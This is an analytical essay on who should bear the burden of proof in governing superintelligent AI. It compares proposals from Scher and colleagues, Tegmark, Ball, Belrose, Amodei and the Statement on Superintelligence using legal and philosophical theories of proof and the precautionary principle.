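# The burden of proof between planned and decentralised approaches to advanced AI

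## The dispute between AI planners and AI decentralists

Several companies are trying to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People who take this prospect seriously disagree about whether the world should pursue it and, if so, how. An AI planner thinks the transition to advanced AI needs a deliberately designed and enforced course, such as a treaty, a licensing system or a single supervised project. An AI decentralist thinks the transition goes better when many independent actors experiment and adapt without a central design. These labels describe views, not organised parties, and many people fit neither well.

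The two sides disagree about facts, above all how likely a catastrophe is. They also disagree about what to do while the facts remain unsettled, and each tends to tell the other to prove its case. A burden of proof is the duty to supply adequate evidence or argument, or else lose by default. If developers bear it, they must stop unless they can show that their systems are safe. If the people who want to stop them bear it, development continues unless those people can show that stopping would do more good than harm. Neither side can currently show much to the other's satisfaction, so much depends on who bears the burden.

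### Planners, decentralists and people in between

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a planner's proposal in detail. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, mainly by restricting computing power. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Anyone with more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would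 have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year, so a cap on computing power alone would soon stop working.

Scher and colleagues do not claim to prove that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they say they will not fully defend their view of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. For their case, it is enough that success is "far from guaranteed", because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. This is a modest standard of proof for imposing a halt, and their standard for lifting it is much higher. Their suggested conditions include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and an established consensus that its methods would work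 on superintelligence. Yet they also write that bans are not usually the best answer to dangerous technologies, and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They concede the ordinary presumption in favour of allowing research, but argue that superintelligence is an exception.

Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He reaches a similar conclusion through a more familiar argument, that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies must.

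Among the decentralists, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a moratorium would make catastrophe more likely, partly because safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on the newest models. The policy analyst Adam Thierer is known for defending "permissionless innovation", which would let people try new technologies without asking for approval first. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark in late 2025, and Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* gives the transcript.

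Much decentralist thinking rests on what economists call the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek set it out in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) as an objection to central economic planning. To allocate resources well, a planner needs an enormous number of particular facts, such as which machine is idle, which supplier is running late, and what a given customer would accept instead. These facts are spread among many people, many of whom could not write them down, and they change daily. Prices remove the need to gather them in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere use less of it without knowing or caring why. Hayek later added that a planner cannot collect some of the relevant knowledge in advance, because it does not exist until firms discover, by competing, what customers want and which methods work.

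Ball makes the same kind of argument about safety standards. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, he describes how standards have usually developed in the United States. People use a technology, courts deal with the harms, practitioners gradually settle on sound practice, and governments write it into law last. He thinks regulators who write the rules first tend to make them "unrealistic and burdensome". His example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose trials average results over large populations. That approach made sense when doctors thought of a disease as one thing, but it suits personalised cancer treatment badly, and a whole industry now depends on it.

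This argument may not fully carry over to superintelligence. When one of Hayek's tin users makes a mistake, that user and everyone else can survive it, which may not be true of a mistake with superintelligence. The race to build it also doesn't look much like a market of scattered tin users. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first such system. They also draw the opposite lesson from ignorance. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they see this as a reason to set the limits on training low.

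But the knowledge problem does raise one difficulty that planners have not resolved. Ball points out that researchers cannot establish whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it. A prohibition that lasts until researchers have evidence of safety may therefore prevent them from getting it. If a specially authorised group does the building instead, that group holds a monopoly, which Ball also thinks is dangerous. He reads the proposal fairly, since Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one condition for ending the halt.

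Many people hold parts of both views. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but he also believes in bottom-up experimentation and says he would accept an FDA for AI only reluctantly. Tegmark is happy to leave most AI to liability law and trial and error. Belrose finds sudden jumps in AI capability very frightening. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that Ball opposes handing the future over to AIs.

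### Two claims about who must prove what

Belrose argues that because governments do not pause most new technologies, the burden of proof falls on those who want to pause AI. In Belrose's view, they should lobby for a moratorium only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute and published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the Statement's backers.

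Suppose that after ten years of argument, experts are still as divided as before about the danger of superintelligence and the damage a ban would do. Under Belrose's rule, training would continue for those ten years, while under the Statement the prohibition would stay in place, even though the evidence is the same in both cases. Each side has made its preferred outcome the default, the one that applies if nobody meets the burden of proof.

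Each side has also set a high bar for the other. Belrose wants clear and significant net benefits from a policy that no one has tried. The signatories want a broad scientific consensus, which a determined minority of scientists could withhold for a long time. They also want public consent, which is reasonable to ask for but separate from proof of safety. Developers cannot secure it with better experiments, because the public might refuse a system that every scientist judged harmless. The organisers seem to intend this. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, they object that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

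How to measure it is also unclear. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to be everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people who are undecided or who want something much milder than a prohibition.

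Both sides defend their default by appealing to precedent. Belrose observes that pauses are rare. Tegmark says that makers of medicines and aircraft must satisfy independent experts before they sell anything, while AI companies are exempt. Both positions have real precedents. Computers, ordinary software and the internet spread without anyone's prior approval, while new drugs and nuclear reactors need it. More examples will not settle which group superintelligence belongs in, because that depends on what superintelligence could do, which the two sides dispute.

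### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked Tegmark and Ball whether governments should ban superintelligence. Ball began by saying that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and he expected any workable definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined a model that solves the open problems in mathematics and speeds up several sciences at once without threatening anybody, and he guessed that one would exist by about 2030.

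Tegmark replied by changing the proposal. He said the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society will not accept, such as help with bioweapons or the overthrow of the government, and leave each company to show that its system will not cause them. A company that could not show this would have to wait until it could. Ball remarked that this was now a licensing regime rather than a ban. The Cognitive Revolution transcript shows that the proposal also explicitly shifts the burden of proof. Tegmark wants the company to do the research and present a safety case, so that politicians do not have to spell out why a system is dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

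He illustrated this with thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly spoke of over 100,000 American victims. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected children worldwide, nearly all of them outside the United States, where the drug never won approval because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data. The true story supports his argument better, because the applicant had to satisfy Kelsey that thalidomide was safe, and failed, without her having to prove that it was harmful.

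Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask for positive statements about turbine blades and how the manufacturer manages risk, not for proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed and pointed to reactor licensing, where by his account the applicant must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. This answers part of the objection, because a bound on a failure rate is a positive claim that engineers know how to argue for. It is harder to say what the corresponding claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark suggested starting with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that the model will not overthrow the US government. He also said that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that he would happily wait 20 years for one. For now, then, his licensing rule would have the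 same effect on superintelligence as the ban it replaced.

Ball said there is "a high burden of proof" on top-down regulation of this kind and "it hasn't been met", though he allowed that one day it might be. He argued that regulatory regimes lock in the assumptions of the people who design them, and that established interests would use a general AI regulator as a "cudgel" against change, for instance by having it block models that displace workers. He would not worry much about a panel that voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, but he would not support it either, and he expects its remit would grow.

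In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that the next models would bring serious biological or cyber capabilities. He said that a model with demonstrable deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill, and Ball later supported SB 53, a narrower successor. So evidence can meet the burden of proof he sets. He says that evidence is missing for extinction, because nobody has shown concretely how it would happen. Tegmark thinks this asks too much, since the makers of thalidomide could not have explained in advance how their drug would injure a child.

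Ball's argument is weakest on timing. He concedes that liability law handles extreme risks badly, because a company that causes $100 trillion of damage cannot pay for it. But liability is the first stage of his plan, and he expects formal standards to emerge over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence arrives. Until then, he relies on physical choke points, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and on his belief that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow a government. Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars, but stops being a good strategy once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, as he thinks is already true of hydrogen bombs.

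Shapira traced the whole disagreement between Ball and Tegmark to their estimates of the risk from AI. Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies stay as free as they were. Shapira suggested that if both men put the risk at 25%, they would want much the same policies. A defender of Ball might doubt that the estimates explain the whole disagreement, because Ball would still fear capture and monopoly if his estimate were higher.

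Belrose is the clearer counterexample. She thinks a pause raises the risk, so she would have more reason to oppose one if she thought the danger was greater.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for limits. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency rules alone were "no longer sufficient" and that governments must do more. In July, AI company employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China.

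Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but President Trump did not. According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, Trump dismissed the risks as something that "won't happen" and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. A government that is sure the harm will not happen has no reason to ask who bears the burden of proof, so development continues. The White House later shifted somewhat. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with an incident hotline to China and an accord that advocated steps on evaluators similar to his own.

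Committed planners found pacing too weak. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti pointed instead to a British bill of 8 September to prohibit superintelligence, and to a similar plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States. The decentralist reply had not changed much either. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause at a conference in November, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

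On 30 November Amodei went further. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the contents: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each successive threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development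 outpacing human control?*

These proposals divide the burden of proof in a way that neither Belrose nor the Statement does. Nobody has to justify AI development as a whole, which remains permitted. But at each threshold the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and under Amodei's scheme the government can stop a model that fails. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but the default is to continue, and Anthropic itself judges whether safe AI is possible.

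It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. According to the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company. Casar answered within hours that Congress should ban any AI too powerful for humans to control.

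## What a burden of proof is and when it may be uneven

Ball told Tegmark that top-down regulation faces a high burden of proof and that nobody has met it. He meant that people who want regulation must provide the evidence, that the evidence must be strong, and that companies may carry on in the meantime. He also assumed that someone can judge whether the evidence is good enough, and he took that role himself in the conversation.

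Lawyers have names for most of these. The legal scholar Solum, in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, separates the burden of production, the duty to raise an issue, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to meet a standard of proof once the issue has been raised. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, such as "more likely than not" in most civil cases or "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if it falls short of that standard, and the default is what happens then. The argumentation theorist Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, similarly defines a burden as a participant, a thesis to prove and a standard to reach. Neither definition includes a judge, because a trial already has one. AI policy often has no judge, so our comparison of the proposals gives the judge a separate column.

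| Proposal | Who must bring evidence | How much is enough | What happens meanwhile | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's rule | Advocates of a pause | Benefits that clearly and significantly outweigh the drawbacks | Development continues | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | By implication, anyone who wants to build it | Broad scientific consensus on safety, plus strong public buy-in | Prohibition | Scientists and the public, with no named body to report their verdict |
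| Tegmark's licensing | The company | A quantitative safety case | The system waits | Independent experts |
| Amodei's thresholds | The company, at each threshold | Adequate safeguards | Development continues to the next threshold | Outside testers, and a government that can block a model |

Who judges the evidence can matter as much as the written standard. A company that has to satisfy only its own safety team carries a light burden, however strict the wording. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, was harder to satisfy than her counterparts abroad.

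### Inquiry and decision

A scientist who doesn't know whether alignment methods will work on superintelligence can leave the question open for years, but a government has to allow or forbid a training run. If ministers don't decide, existing law determines whether the run can go ahead. Solum makes the same point about courts, which have to find for one party or the other even when there is little evidence.

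Walton borrows an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man finds a purse on a crowded pavement, and a stranger claims it. The man is unsure whether it belongs to the stranger, so he keeps it until the stranger describes exactly what is inside. Until then, the man's doubt determines who holds the purse without resolving who owns it.

People arguing about AI often move from an open question of fact to a decision about policy without noticing. Some argue that nobody has proved superintelligence would be dangerous, so companies should carry on. Others argue that nobody has proved it would be safe, so companies should stop. Both premises may well be true, but each conclusion needs a further premise about what should happen while the question stays open, and people usually disagree about that premise.

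### When the aim is truth

The philosophers Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, reject the view, common in critical thinking textbooks, that in almost any argument one side bears the burden of proof and the other wins by default. They define having the burden as being "rationally required to argue for or provide evidence for your position". One side's burden is heavier when it must provide better evidence or arguments than the other. They hold that an uneven burden is legitimate only when it serves the purpose of the discussion. It usually doesn't when the purpose is to find the truth, because it holds the default view to a lower standard than its rivals.

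Dare and Kingsbury give the example of stomach ulcers, where they say doctors put too heavy a burden of proof on a new theory. Doctors in the early 1980s believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's submission to its annual meeting, one of eight it turned down out of 67. A double-blind trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think both sides of a dispute have to reach the same standard. They accept that a challenger to an established theory usually has more work to do, but only because the theory's defenders did their share earlier and can now point to it.

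Courts and debating societies do use uneven burdens, but Dare and Kingsbury reply that neither aims mainly to find the truth. A New Zealand judge dismissed a cannabis charge against Chris Fowlie because the police had searched him illegally, although they had found the drug in his pocket. Someone who only wanted to know whether Fowlie had cannabis would not ignore the drug in his pocket. Criminal courts also protect people's rights, and the presumption of innocence is part of that protection. It governs how a court treats the accused, and a judge can apply it while privately thinking that the accused probably did it.

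The paper puts safety in the same group. Suppose a handyman comes to clear the gutters of a two-storey house and finds his ladder too short. The owner tells him he can use the one in the garage. The handyman may fairly ask for some assurance that it will hold him. He asks only because he doesn't want to fall. In the paper's words, "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls".

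On this account, whether to permit the training of superintelligence is a safety question, and an uneven burden could be legitimate. But the decision depends on factual questions, for which the burden is even. Someone who says that current alignment methods will work on superintelligence needs as much evidence as someone who says they won't. Ball's estimate of 0.01% and Tegmark's estimate of 90% both need support.

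The ulcer case raises both kinds of question, as Dare and Kingsbury concede. The old acid treatment healed about 95% of patients within weeks and had few side effects, while the first antibiotics had more. So doctors had some reason to be slow to change their prescriptions, even if they had no good reason to dismiss the theory.

### Two kinds of burden

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) replied in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* that the phrase "burden of proof" covers two different duties. An attitudinal burden means "being required to possess sufficient evidential support for one's position". A dialectical burden is the duty "to provide sufficient evidential support for one's position as part of a deliberative process". They compare the two duties to those of a foreigner in the United States, who needs to have a visa at all times but has to show it only at places like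 Newark airport.

Anyone who takes a stance on a claim needs evidence for it, a requirement called an attitudinal burden. Finding the evidence meets the burden but doesn't remove it, and the burden can't be passed to someone else. Aijaz and colleagues argue that this burden is uneven in only one situation, which they call an expected utility imbalance: acting on the claim if it is false would do more harm than acting on it would do good if it is true, and the alternative carries no comparable risk. For example, a handyman needs good grounds for believing a ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can decide not to climb it while staying agnostic about whether it is safe.

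The burden of proof is even when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. For example, if a driver who is late for an appointment reaches an unexpected fork in the road, a wrong turn either way is equally bad, so she should require equally strong evidence for either direction. The burden is also even when people want only the truth, since whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount.

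A dialectical burden concerns who should speak next and how much work they have to do. Once one side discharges it, it can pass to the other. Because time is limited, the burden is often uneven even among people who care only about the truth. If someone says that dinosaurs are extinct, a person who disagrees should explain why, but someone who says that the Crimean War was faked should make their own case first. If one party has evidence that the others could inspect, it is quicker for that party to produce it than for everyone else to look for it. Aijaz and colleagues treat these as rules of thumb. For instance, when an outlandish rumour is spreading fast, it may be better to rebut it at once than to wait for its proponents to defend it.

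The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Aijaz and colleagues read Dare and Kingsbury's earlier paper as a claim about attitudinal burdens, and say they agree with it on that reading. The reading is slightly awkward, because Dare and Kingsbury define a burden as a duty to argue or provide evidence, which sounds dialectical. But they already allow uneven burdens that help people reach the truth, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often uneven burdens do this.

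The distinction is still useful for the AI dispute. Ball complains that nobody has shown concretely how AI would cause extinction. That is a fair dialectical demand, since most people find the claim extraordinary and those who make it ought to explain it. But a bad explanation isn't evidence that the risk is tiny, and Ball needs separate grounds to believe that. Similarly, a planner who points out that no company has produced a safety case for superintelligence hasn't shown that catastrophe is likely, but may have shown enough to justify refusing permission if the stakes are uneven in the way the handyman's are.

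### Grounds for putting the burden on one side

People usually put the burden of proof on a party because it proposes the act, holds the evidence, creates a risk for others or makes the less probable claim, or because wrongly deciding in its favour would do more damage than wrongly deciding against it. An example is a dispute between a company that wants to train a superintelligent system and a government that wants to ban such training.

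The company is proposing a new kind of system, and the government is proposing a new kind of prohibition. Walton discusses a debate among Rhode Island legislators over no-fault car insurance, in which it seemed that reformers had to show that their system was enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of switching. He thinks that trouble is just one more factor to weigh, and that reformers have no special duty to prove their case. If so, "whoever proposes must prove" does little to settle who has the burden until people agree which course counts as the change, and each side picks the baseline that suits it.

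Access to evidence is a clearer reason to put the burden of proof on the company. Dare and Kingsbury note that tax law makes taxpayers prove their income because they have the records. An AI company likewise knows how it trained its model, what its internal tests found and what went wrong. Walton describes a similar argument about imported drug ingredients, made after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed patients. The FDA had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe, and a member of a congressional committee proposed making the importer show that it was safe instead.

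The burden of proof can also affect whether people keep or gather evidence. Solum imagines a company that shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues. Nobody can say what the files contained, so the court can't tell which decision is most likely to be correct. It can still presume that the files would have hurt the company's case, which gives other companies a reason to keep theirs. By the same reasoning, if critics had to prove that AI systems were dangerous, a company could help itself by not running tests that might prove it.

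But the party with the evidence may also have the most reason to hide it. The seller of a used car knows far more about it than the buyer, yet under the old rule of "buyer beware" the buyer has to do the checking. Dare and Kingsbury suggest that the rule makes sense because the buyer wants the faults to come out. An AI company has the evidence, as the taxpayer does, but like the car seller it would prefer to keep any faults quiet. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a sensible response, since they would have inside access and less reason to hide bad news.

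The company's advantage also has limits. It knows about the systems it has built, and nobody has built superintelligence. The government knows more about some questions, such as whether it could detect secret training abroad, so it would be odd to ask the company for that evidence.

Both companies and planners can impose burdens on other people. If a company is wrong, people who never agreed to the experiment may die, which seems to favour the planner. But a ban also burdens others, including patients who would have gained from faster research and chip owners who would have to admit inspectors. Officials can also abuse the power to enforce it. The Harvard law professor Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that a demanding standard makes it harder for police and prosecutors to pursue a regime's political opponents. He adds that this is arguably a reason for demanding standards in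 any case the government brings, civil or criminal. The worry is greater for licensing than for a flat limit on computing power, because an official who decides on licences one at a time has more room to punish an unfriendly company.

Which claim is less probable beforehand depends a good deal on how it is worded. "A computer program will kill everyone" sounds improbable, like the claim about the Crimean War, but "a company will build something far cleverer than its own staff and keep control of it at the first attempt" also sounds improbable to many people. Earlier chatbots did not cause a catastrophe, and that track record favours the company when it releases an ordinary new chatbot, but there is no track record for superintelligence.

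Solum distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from ignorance, where they can't. Under ignorance, treating every possibility as equally likely gives an answer that depends on how one divides the possibilities. Safety has a probability of one half if the options are "safe" and "unsafe", but one third if they are "safe", "harmful but recoverable" and "fatal", even though the evidence is the same. Solum concludes that under ignorance the burden of proof has to be assigned on grounds other than accuracy, such as incentives or fairness.

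The planner's best argument for an uneven burden of proof is that one mistake could do far more harm than the other. If wrongly permitting superintelligence could end in extinction, while wrongly forbidding it would only delay some benefits, the stakes are as lopsided as in the handyman example. This argument assumes that a ban would reduce the danger, which Belrose denies, and that the ban itself would do only modest harm, which Ball denies.

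Access to evidence is a reason to put the burden on the company, and so is the harm mistakes could do, if a ban would work. The danger of abuse is a reason to put it on the government, and the other grounds can favour either side. This conflict is less troubling if the burden can be divided between them. A company can owe evidence about what its systems do, while a government that wants a ban owes evidence that the ban is enforceable and would do more good than harm.

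Walton would go further and give both sides an equal burden at the start, even where the public faces grave harm. In his view, someone who alleges serious and irreversible harm needs only a little evidence at first. The other side must then show that its proposal is safe, to a standard that depends on how severe and how likely the harm is and what benefits the proposal offers. AI planners can easily produce this initial evidence, and so can their opponents, who can point out that a worldwide ban might need surveillance that would be hard to dismantle. Each side would then have to defend the safety of its own proposal, which seems about right.

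### How much evidence is enough

Kaplow finds it strange that lawyers have written so little about why the standard of proof should be what it is. He suspects that "more likely than not" appeals to them largely because 50% is an obvious number. He would choose the threshold based on its consequences.

Suppose courts start to require less evidence before they fine a firm for pollution. More polluters will expect a fine, and some will stop polluting. Some innocent firms will also start to fear a mistaken fine and give up useful work. Kaplow calls the first effect deterrence and the second chilling. The best evidence threshold is the one at which lowering it slightly further would do as much harm through chilling as good through deterrence.

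In his made-up example, the change raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. Each act does 300 of damage, so preventing one is worth about 195. The change also raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, and each harmless act it deters loses a benefit of about 11. The change is therefore worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one. This calculation doesn't include the probability that a particular defendant is guilty, so the best threshold need not be 50%.

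Licences and bans are a little different, because they control what people do next instead of punishing what they have done. Here Kaplow compares the regulator to a doctor choosing a treatment. Some of the acts that people want permission for would be harmful and some harmless, and the evidence separates them imperfectly. At the best threshold,

H × p × (D − b) = S × q × v

H is the number of harmful acts that people propose, and S is the number of safe ones. A harmful act has a chance p of producing evidence exactly at the threshold, and a safe act has a chance q. D is the damage a harmful act does, b is its average benefit to the person who does it, and v is the average benefit of a safe act. The left side of the equation is what the regulator gains by being slightly stricter, and the right side is what it loses. The "more likely than not" standard omits the last term on each side, so it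 ignores how much good or harm is at stake.

Suppose a regulator must decide on 100 proposals with equally worrying evidence, of which 10 would turn out harmful. Each proposal brings a benefit of 50, and each harmful one also does 1,000 of damage, for a net loss of 950. Forbidding all of them saves 10 × 950, or 9,500, and loses 90 × 50, or 4,500. The regulator should forbid them, although each is 90% likely to be harmless. Now suppose 80 of the 100 are harmful, but each harmful one does only 60 of damage, for a net loss of 10. Forbidding them all saves 80 × 10, or 800, and loses 20 × 50, or 1,000, so the regulator should allow them, although most will do harm. Kaplow's own example is the driving test, where an examiner should want more assurance from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary motorist.

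This helps to explain an apparent double standard in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want little proof before imposing a halt and a great deal before lifting it. If a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, then lifting the halt requires more than 90% confidence that extinction will not follow. Both demands come from the same threshold, so a decentralist who objects to the second has to dispute the first.

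In a footnote, Kaplow says that for this kind of decision the default is immaterial, except perhaps to break ties. Once a regulator has a threshold, the current evidence falls on one side or the other, so someone has always met the burden. That would make much of the quarrel between Belrose and the Statement's signatories unnecessary. But the regulator needs at least rough figures to put into the equation. It may have them for drivers and drugs, where there are many past cases. A first superintelligence has no predecessors, which puts it much closer to what Solum calls ignorance. Where people can't agree even roughly on the figures, the default decides the matter.

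The equation also assumes that enforcing a prohibition costs nothing. Kaplow observes that a utility can hardly run a nuclear power plant in secret, while people sell banned drugs everywhere. Training a frontier model is currently hard to hide, like running a power plant, because it takes an enormous data centre. It will become easier to hide if better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed.

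A licensing rule also changes what people do before they apply. Drug companies choose their research with the approval process in mind, so Kaplow would count the harmful activity a rule deters and the useful activity it discourages, as well as the harms and benefits of the decisions themselves. A demanding AI licence would discourage some companies from building dangerous systems and others from building useful ones. It would also give companies a reason to pay for safety research if they thought they could achieve a result that would win them a licence.

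## The precautionary principle

Kaplow's equation only helps a regulator who can estimate how many proposals are harmful and how much damage each would do. The precautionary principle is for cases where nobody can make those estimates. Read and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle under fire*, trace it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "fore-care" principle, and date its rise in European environmental policy to the mid-1970s. Its supporters had cases like asbestos in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded such dangers because nobody had proved that the substance caused the disease, and that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

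AI planners often argue similarly. But the principle has many versions, and some leave open who has to prove what.

### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A minister can't refuse to act merely because the science is unsettled, but she can still object that a measure costs too much or that the damage would be minor. Principle 15 doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone.

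Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. They dropped the requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible, and added that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The organisers complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had injured them. They wanted the people responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness".

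Suppose a company wants to train a much larger model and experts disagree about the danger. Under the Rio Declaration, the company can't defeat a proposed safety rule just by pointing to the disagreement, but the government still has to show that the rule is worth its cost. Under the Wingspread Statement, the company has to show that the training run is safe, and it can't go ahead if the experts stay divided.

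Only Wingspread reverses the burden of proof, so a planner who wants developers to prove safety can't cite Rio as support. That limits what the planner can claim, because nearly every government accepted Rio, while a few dozen people wrote Wingspread at a weekend meeting. Ball could accept Rio without changing his mind about much, since he already supports SB 53 and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

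Wingspread also leaves out the standard of proof. Van den Belt, in *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that shifting the burden makes sense only once someone specifies how much proof is enough. He quotes the French campaign group Attac, which wanted to prohibit field trials of genetically modified crops until scientists had proved "a total absence of risk". Nobody could meet that standard for crops or anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a misreading of the principle, which it says requires proponents to prove safety only to some threshold. Two countries could therefore both follow Wingspread even if one licensed nearly every AI model and the other licensed none.

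It is also unclear who counts as a proponent. Read and O'Riordan support reversing the burden of proof, but they place it on anyone who proposes "to introduce or regulate" a new technology. By their description, a government that proposed a worldwide AI ban would have to show that the ban would not cause avoidable danger.

Shifting the burden is also different from restricting an activity. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, compares nine formulations of the principle and finds that people often treat a reversed burden as the most extreme kind of restriction. He puts it on a separate scale, from a little proof in a few cases to complete proof in all of them. A light burden on developers might stop very little. Tegmark's licensing rule shifts the burden and makes approval depend on the results, while the Statement on Superintelligence imposes a halt directly.

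### Harm, knowledge and response

Most versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts. If an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and people know enough about the threat, then a certain response is due.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat exists, without full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
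| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat exists, though nobody has fully established cause and effect | Take precautions and make the proponent prove its case |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Harms up to human extinction | Scientists have not agreed that it can be done safely | Prohibit development |

Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, applied this scheme to AI. It judged that AI clearly meets the harm condition, because many experts believe AI could threaten life as we know it. It doubted that AI meets the knowledge condition, because experts disagree so much, and concluded that the principle probably offers little help.

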